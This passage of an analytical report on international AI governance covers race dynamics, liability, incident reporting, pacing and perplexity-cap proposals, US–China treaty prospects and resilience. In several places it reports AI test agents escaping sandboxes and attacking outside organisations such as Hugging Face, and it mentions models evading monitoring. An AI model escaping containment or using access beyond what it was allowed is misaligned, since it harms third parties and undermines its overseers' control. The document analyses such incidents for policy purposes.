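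A registry of plans could fail in the same way where acting is costly. Mengesha partly anticipates this by suggesting that companies post a bond and lose it if they don't act as promised. Even without a bond, a registry should help in cases like Hugging Face's, where the companies were willing to cooperate but had no procedure for doing so. It would also avoid the danger in the race model, as long as the plans revealed how developers would respond to an emergency but not how close they were to winning.

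### Does AI development meet the conditions for a "structural tragedy"?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions for diagnosing a problem in which everyone loses and nobody can easily stop. The paper applies them to working hours, which have fallen much less than productivity has risen, and then to AI.

| Condition | Does AI development meet it? |
|---|---|
| Several independent actors, none able to solve the problem alone | Yes |
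| Each chooses between restraint and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others | Mostly, though a company can also choose something in between |
| Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do | Disputed |
| Everyone prefers restraint by all to restraint by none | Depends on the risk of disaster |
| Serious obstacles to enforcing an agreement | Yes, though very large data centres are partly visible |

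The third and fourth conditions matter most. Together they guarantee that, in a single round, the only stable outcome is for everyone to press ahead. Earlier versions of the paper also concluded that this bad outcome would persist. In a November 2026 revision, Dasdan stopped presenting that conclusion as a theorem and now treats it as a hypothesis.

On the third condition, Dasdan argues that by pressing ahead, a developer gains a decisive lead if its rivals hold back and avoids falling behind if they don't. Some evidence supports this. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. Yet OpenAI slowed its research after the July attack, and Anthropic halted a whole category of tests, both without waiting for competitors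 to do the same. These measures were brief, and the companies sacrificed less than they would have by giving up a new model.

Theory does not settle the matter either. Dasdan cites one formal model in which the condition holds only for some costs and benefits, and another paper that describes the race as a problem of trust. In the race model above, two developers who know nothing about their capabilities choose full safety without any agreement once μ reaches 2. If AI development works this way, it is a coordination game, and developers mainly need assurance that their rivals are being careful too.

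The fourth condition fails for a company that expects to win and thinks the prize is worth the danger. Dasdan replies that a disaster would also hit the winner, that nobody can be sure of winning, and that a lead may not last. These arguments are persuasive only if developers believe the danger is large. Dasdan does not estimate how large it is, and acknowledges that companies may discount it.

Even if both conditions hold, developers who meet again and again can sometimes keep an agreement by threatening to resume the race if they catch anyone cheating. Dasdan shows that, without false alarms or outside penalties, this threat works only if

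*G* / *v* ≤ ψ × δ / (1 − δ).

Here *G* is what a developer gains by cheating for one year, and *v* is how much better off it is each year if all developers show restraint than if they all race. The chance of detection is ψ, and δ is how much the developer values next year compared with this one.

Suppose cheating for a year brings three times the yearly benefit of the agreement. If δ is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as the others have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If δ is 0.7, perhaps because the developer expects the race to end soon, the agreement fails even when detection is certain. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but the example suggests better monitoring alone may not be enough when progress is fast.

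Dasdan also scores AI as a harder case than climate change or nuclear weapons. The scores are one person's judgements, so the ranking is weak evidence.

### Whose harm do the rules count?

Company policies come closest to counting harm to people in every country, because their thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of where its victims might live. But each company writes its own policy and can change it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows a developer to lower its safeguards if another has passed the same capability threshold without them. That makes sense for a single company in a weakest-link problem, where overall safety depends on the least careful developer, since the company's extra care no longer prevents much harm. But if every developer followed this approach, safeguards across the industry would fall to the level of the least careful developer.

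California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. According to KQED, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running in July. The law defines these incidents by how serious the harm is, so deaths abroad could count. But the report goes to a state office rather than the public, so foreign victims might never hear of it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, still considers it strong, though he had to soften it to get it passed.

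At the national level, the United States has mostly voluntary commitments and proposed laws. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives people harmed by a model no new legal claim, whether they live in the United States or abroad. Bills on frontier AI are pending in Congress. If one passes, the agency that writes the detailed rules would normally assess them under Circular A-4, which puts domestic effects first.

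The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, but the Act defines that risk by its impact on the EU market, so harm that stayed entirely outside Europe would seem not to count. Other countries may still benefit, because a developer that makes a model safer for Europeans will often sell the same version elsewhere.

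China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, so they do not cover a model that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

Even within the United States, officials tend to focus on harm to their own residents. The states that wrote to OpenAI in August complained, in the Iowa Attorney General's words, of a risk to "their states". A country with no frontier developer and a small market has to rely on rules that other governments wrote mainly for their own people.

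### Would liability and reputation be enough?

AI companies may not need new rules, because they already stand to lose enough from an accident. A developer that harms outsiders can face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. After July, OpenAI and Anthropic did more than any law required. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If he wins, OpenAI could lose far more than Hugging Face did. That would give other developers a strong reason to be careful.

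This argument works best when the damage is moderate and the victim knows whom to blame. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but learned who only when OpenAI told it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know they had been victims. If half of all incidents are traced to the developer, and courts then make it pay 40 percent of the damage, the developer can expect to pay for 20 percent of the total damage. Under the share model, it would reject any precaution that prevents less than five dollars of damage for each dollar spent. Limited liability would further reduce its share of a very large disaster.

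Reputation has a different weakness, which is that customers have no reason to leave a careless developer if they think its competitors have the same problem. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman answered the lawsuit by saying it singled out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". If customers agree, an accident at one company damages the reputation of the whole industry, and each developer again bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness. Hugging Face itself showed little interest in a dispute. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, and the two companies worked together on the investigation.

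Developers can be held liable for harm in other countries only if foreign victims can sue and collect damages. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. The case may show whether a government outside the United States can make an American developer pay for harm to its people, though it does not involve an escaped agent.

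## Proposals for international AI governance and what the cases say about them

A lawsuit such as British Columbia's can compensate people only after the harm, but other proposals are meant to work sooner. Scientific panels and stress tests would help governments see a danger, and incident reports would pass on a warning. The most disputed proposals would slow the development of AI. In early December 2026, almost all of these proposals were voluntary or unfinished.

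### Scientific panels and stress tests

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create its own scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Chinese research institutes wrote most of that document, which recommends a global system centred on the UN. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

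Both groups of scientists review existing research, but companies keep much of the most useful evidence to themselves. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed in the company's own records for about three months. An annual review is also slow for a technology that changes within months, and is better suited to settling arguments about the science. Members of the ozone treaty used regular scientific reviews to tighten limits they had already agreed on.

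A stress test would examine what happens to banks, hospitals and ports if a widely used AI model fails. The test has to cover several countries at once because each may be counting on the same backup. Suppose three companies supply AI services worldwide, and each serves 80 million users and has room for 100 million. If one fails, its customers need 80 million places and the other two have only 40 million. A country with 10 million of those customers would find enough room if it ran the test alone. Eight such countries could all pass their own tests, even though there would be places for only half of their combined users.

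The IMF's evaluators recommended tougher stress tests for finance. The nearest equivalent for AI is the joint testing of advanced models that the United States promoted through an international network of AI safety institutes. Those tests examine the models rather than the hospitals and banks that depend on them. The best argument against stress tests is that Iceland's banks passed theirs shortly before they collapsed.

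### Incident reports and legal protection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publicly disclose serious incidents involving their models. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also welcomes steps by the White House towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Governments could share only the incidents they knew about, so companies would still have to tell them what had happened.

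A company that finds a hidden incident has reasons to keep quiet. Suppose disclosure would cost it *D* in lawsuits and lost business. If it hides the incident, there is a chance *q* that somebody else will expose it. It then faces costs of *L*, plus a penalty *F* for concealment. The company gains by reporting if

*D* < *q* × (*L* + *F*).

Take the case where *D* and *L* are both $50 million and *q* is 30 percent:

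| | Penalty for concealment needed to make reporting pay |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $117 million |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of disclosure to $20 million | $17 million |
| Outside evaluators raise the chance of exposure to 60% | $33 million |
| Both | None |

The 1998 American law on Year 2000 disclosures shows that a legislature can provide such protection quickly. Victims of AI incidents could reasonably object that a company might report an incident just to escape paying for it. A law could prevent that by keeping the report out of court but leaving the company liable for the harm, though lawyers would then argue about which evidence came from the report. Employees need protection too, and California's law already gives some protection to those who report catastrophic dangers.

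The second row from the bottom corresponds to another of Amodei's proposals, "embedded evaluators" who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its staff. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei says the White House accord encourages similar steps. Evaluators could detect problems that AI companies would not report, as air-monitoring stations detected CFC-11 emissions that producers would not report. But evaluators need the company's permission to work there, whereas a monitoring station in South Korea could detect Chinese emissions without China's permission.

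Public databases cannot replace reports from inside companies. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The OECD collects these incidents from the news, so the rise partly reflects how much journalists write about AI. The count would also miss any incident that only the developer knows about.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

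In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, among the signatories. Anthropic also endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the means to slow down, which is easier to agree on than a slowdown, and the letter committed no company to using those means.

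Amodei's November essay goes further, proposing legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The legislation would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. None of this was law in early December.

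The speed limit addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Companies already use AI for much routine research. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. Under his plan, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

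Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely if they make the right choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it.

### What one company's delay buys

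Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from the project's own model of how AI speeds up AI research. It covers only the postponed training run and assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. A commenter on the forum LessWrong notes that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could add to the delay.

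A waiting period loses much of its force for a similar reason. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 12 units of research. A company completes two units a month with its current model and would complete three with its new one. If it uses the new model at once, it needs four months. If it waits two months, it completes four units with the old model and the remaining eight in another two and two-thirds months. The two-month wait has bought only 20 days:

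delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed).

Each later model brings another wait, so the delays add up. Two groups have run the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the total:

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
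| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | AI research 2 months later; white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

*Superintelligence* here means AI far more capable than people. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

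In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could well lose customers by releasing later. But if its research fell behind by only a few days, the company gave up less of its position than six weeks suggests. The delay is therefore modest evidence of what a company will sacrifice.

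Its value also depends on how Anthropic uses the time. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards, so preventing one theft might matter more than the three days themselves.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. It seems plausible that this would spread practices that are cheap and attract staff, but it is harder to believe that recruitment alone would persuade a rival to postpone its most important product.

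In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving defends a stronger version of a unilateral pause. One company would stop its capability research and move the staff to safety and products. To limit its losses, it would resume the research if the others did not follow. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise in advance to pause if others do, because each would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped.

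### Capability limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

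As a shared measure, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives the correct pieces probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely answers. Lower perplexity is better. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity.

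Kaplan welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thinks a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. It misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems or behaving well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives scores from a combined measure of capability:

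| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

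Companies could also cheat by inflating a capable model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity because it gives some correct answers a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick, but a smaller distortion might be harder to find. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 gives one piece of text in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in four. Its perplexity rises to about 4.5, although its other predictions are as good as before.

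Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If that also holds for the leading companies, an honest cap could roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training.

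They also worry about an *overhang*, progress that companies have made but may not use. If researchers kept finding better algorithms under a cap, a company could catch up quickly once someone lifted or broke it, and a thief could use those discoveries at once. They still support a cap if a competent third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and members could improve the rules later.

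Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they are harder to reduce to one number that rivals would accept. Ben Lorica makes a similar argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

In Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiment, groups failed when they didn't know where the danger lay. Nobody knows at what capability AI becomes uncontrollable, but companies can agree on a definite limit. The experiment suggests that such a limit could help, but it would need enforcing. When the threshold in the game was known, fear of disaster kept groups from crossing it. A company that passes an agreed limit will usually suffer no disaster, so the proposal needs penalties, which it lacks.

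### A treaty with China

The AI Futures Project thinks limits within the United States cannot make the risk very small. Lifland expects companies to need many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, far longer than the American lead over China. The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

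Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he would keep American export controls on advanced chips. So far, the clearest official result is work towards a hotline, which falls well short of a treaty that limits AI.

A treaty would need inspections. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and inspectors can at least find a large data centre. Larsen and colleagues would check a perplexity limit by having auditors read a company's algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Closer inspections would detect cheating better, but they would also teach a foreign government a great deal about the model and could help a rival copy it.

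Advanced chips seem a natural basis for trade terms like the ozone treaty's, but a trade penalty encourages a country to join only if joining ends the penalty. China could escape the ozone treaty's trade limits by becoming a member, whereas the chip controls that Amodei wants to keep would remain in place during cooperation. They may slow China down without giving it a reason to accept a limit. The World Internet Conference's report says such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may damage the technological lead of the countries that impose them. Its Chinese writers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but offering to relax the controls in return for inspections would at least give the United States something to bargain with.

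### Would controls help China or the leading companies?

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. The United States could therefore probably adopt one alone and keep a small lead, if Chinese progress did not speed up. A delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead. The objection that controls would hand the lead to China is thus weak against Amodei's waiting period but strong against a long pause by the United States alone, which is why the AI Futures Project wants an agreement.

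Another complaint is that the leading companies want rules that keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit for audits and paperwork. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue for one with sales of $100 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

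The complaint applies less well to capability limits, because a cap stops the leader first and lets other companies catch up. Waiting periods could have the same effect. The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 would spread power across more companies and countries. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, a larger number of evenly matched competitors usually makes a disaster more likely, so a rule that protects competition would need to limit the race as well.

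### Resilience first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan proposed a different priority in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities.

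The share model supports them. A country that secures its hospitals and power stations keeps most of the benefit, so it has reason to pay for this without a treaty. Such defences also help against criminals and foreign models beyond the reach of American law. During the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, stockpiles, alternative routes and buyers who switched products provided much of the world's protection, and none of these required Iran's cooperation.

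But resilience is also a collective problem, because a poor country may be unable to afford good defences and attackers can use its computers to reach others. Voters do not reliably reward preparation either, as Healy and Malhotra found for natural disasters. Some harms also leave little to rebuild, so Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat preventing a disaster and recovering from it as separate barriers. They point out that both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure, so a failure could also destroy the means of recovering from it.

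Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that safety rules would keep AI spreading slowly in high-consequence tasks. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes this with the example of a hugely influential website that had just released an untested update. The example makes slow adoption an unsafe assumption where an accident at one firm can hurt people elsewhere, though it does not show that hospitals or power stations will be as careless.

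### When to slow, separate or duplicate systems

Sienicki and Sienicki note that essential institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure may fail at the same time. Operators can reduce this dependence in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

Installing updates at a few organisations before the rest can limit the damage from a faulty update. Suppose 1,000 firms use an AI service, and one update in 500 contains a fault that would stop a firm's work. If ten firms install each update a day early, they will discover most such faults in time to protect the other 990. But if the update also closes a security hole, waiting leaves those 990 firms exposed for another day. If a breach and a faulty update do equal damage, waiting makes sense as long as the chance of an attack on a firm that day is below one in 500. Once attackers are using the hole widely, everyone should install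 the update at once.

Separation makes most sense where a link offers little benefit to the people it endangers. Hugging Face gained nothing from being within reach of OpenAI's test agents. Cutting the agents off from the internet would have protected it, though the tests would have taught OpenAI less about how the agents behave online. In daily use, partial separation is often cheaper. A hospital could let an AI agent read its appointment book but have a person approve each change. Approving 2,000 changes a day at 15 seconds each would take a little over eight hours, which would require about one extra employee. For 200,000 changes a day, the hospital would need about a hundred extra employees, so it would do better to check only the changes that could harm a patient.

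Separating AI systems by country has a larger drawback. A government that banned foreign AI models would avoid some of their failures, but its banks and hospitals would depend more heavily on a few domestic models.

Services that cannot stop need a backup that differs from the main system. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail on 1 percent of days. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one day in 10,000. If they share a model, and a tenth of each system's failures come from faults in that model, both fail on about one day in 900, roughly eleven times as often. A second supplier takes money and staff time and may do the work less well, but Hugging Face relied on such an alternative to analyse the attack in July.

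Under the share model, a firm will buy too little of this protection if its failure would mostly hurt others. Regulators therefore have more reason to require it of banks and power companies than of shops.

### What carries over from earlier cases

AI is more like CFCs than carbon dioxide because a few private companies build the most capable models, and governments can regulate those companies through ordinary domestic law. DuPont wanted limits on CFCs to apply to its competitors as well, and OpenAI now makes the same argument about AI. In its November proposal, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". A company that has lost ground by being cautious has a commercial reason to want its rivals held to the same limits. That support may fade when legislators work out the details, since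 each company will prefer the limits that hurt it least.

Starting with modest limits and revising them, as the ozone treaty's members did, also suits AI, but AI limits would need faster revision. The ozone treaty's members took three years to turn a 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out. They could tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification, and an AI treaty would need a body that can do so within weeks. Under Amodei's plan, a domestic agency could similarly lengthen the waiting period without a new law.

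It took six years to discover the illegal CFC-11, and a similar delay would do far more damage under an AI treaty. If one government secretly broke an AI limit for even one year, it might gain a lead that the others could not close. Governments would know this when deciding whether to sign, so they would demand closer inspection than any member of the ozone treaty accepted.

AI's military value makes that demand hard to meet. A country that stayed out of the ozone treaty could hope for cheap refrigerators, but the loss of trade outweighed that benefit. A government that expects AI to decide its next war will not give it up for better access to chips, and may suspect that its rival won't either. A participation clause could solve only part of this problem. An AI treaty might need only the United States and China to take effect, which would make the negotiation smaller than any climate summit,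 but either country could then block it.

Agreements on incidents require less of both governments. Each would benefit from hearing that an escaped AI agent threatened its hospitals, and neither would have to stop building AI to send the warning. But a government might not disclose a software flaw that its own spies were using. The hotline is therefore more likely to carry warnings about accidents that threaten both countries than about weaknesses that one side could exploit.
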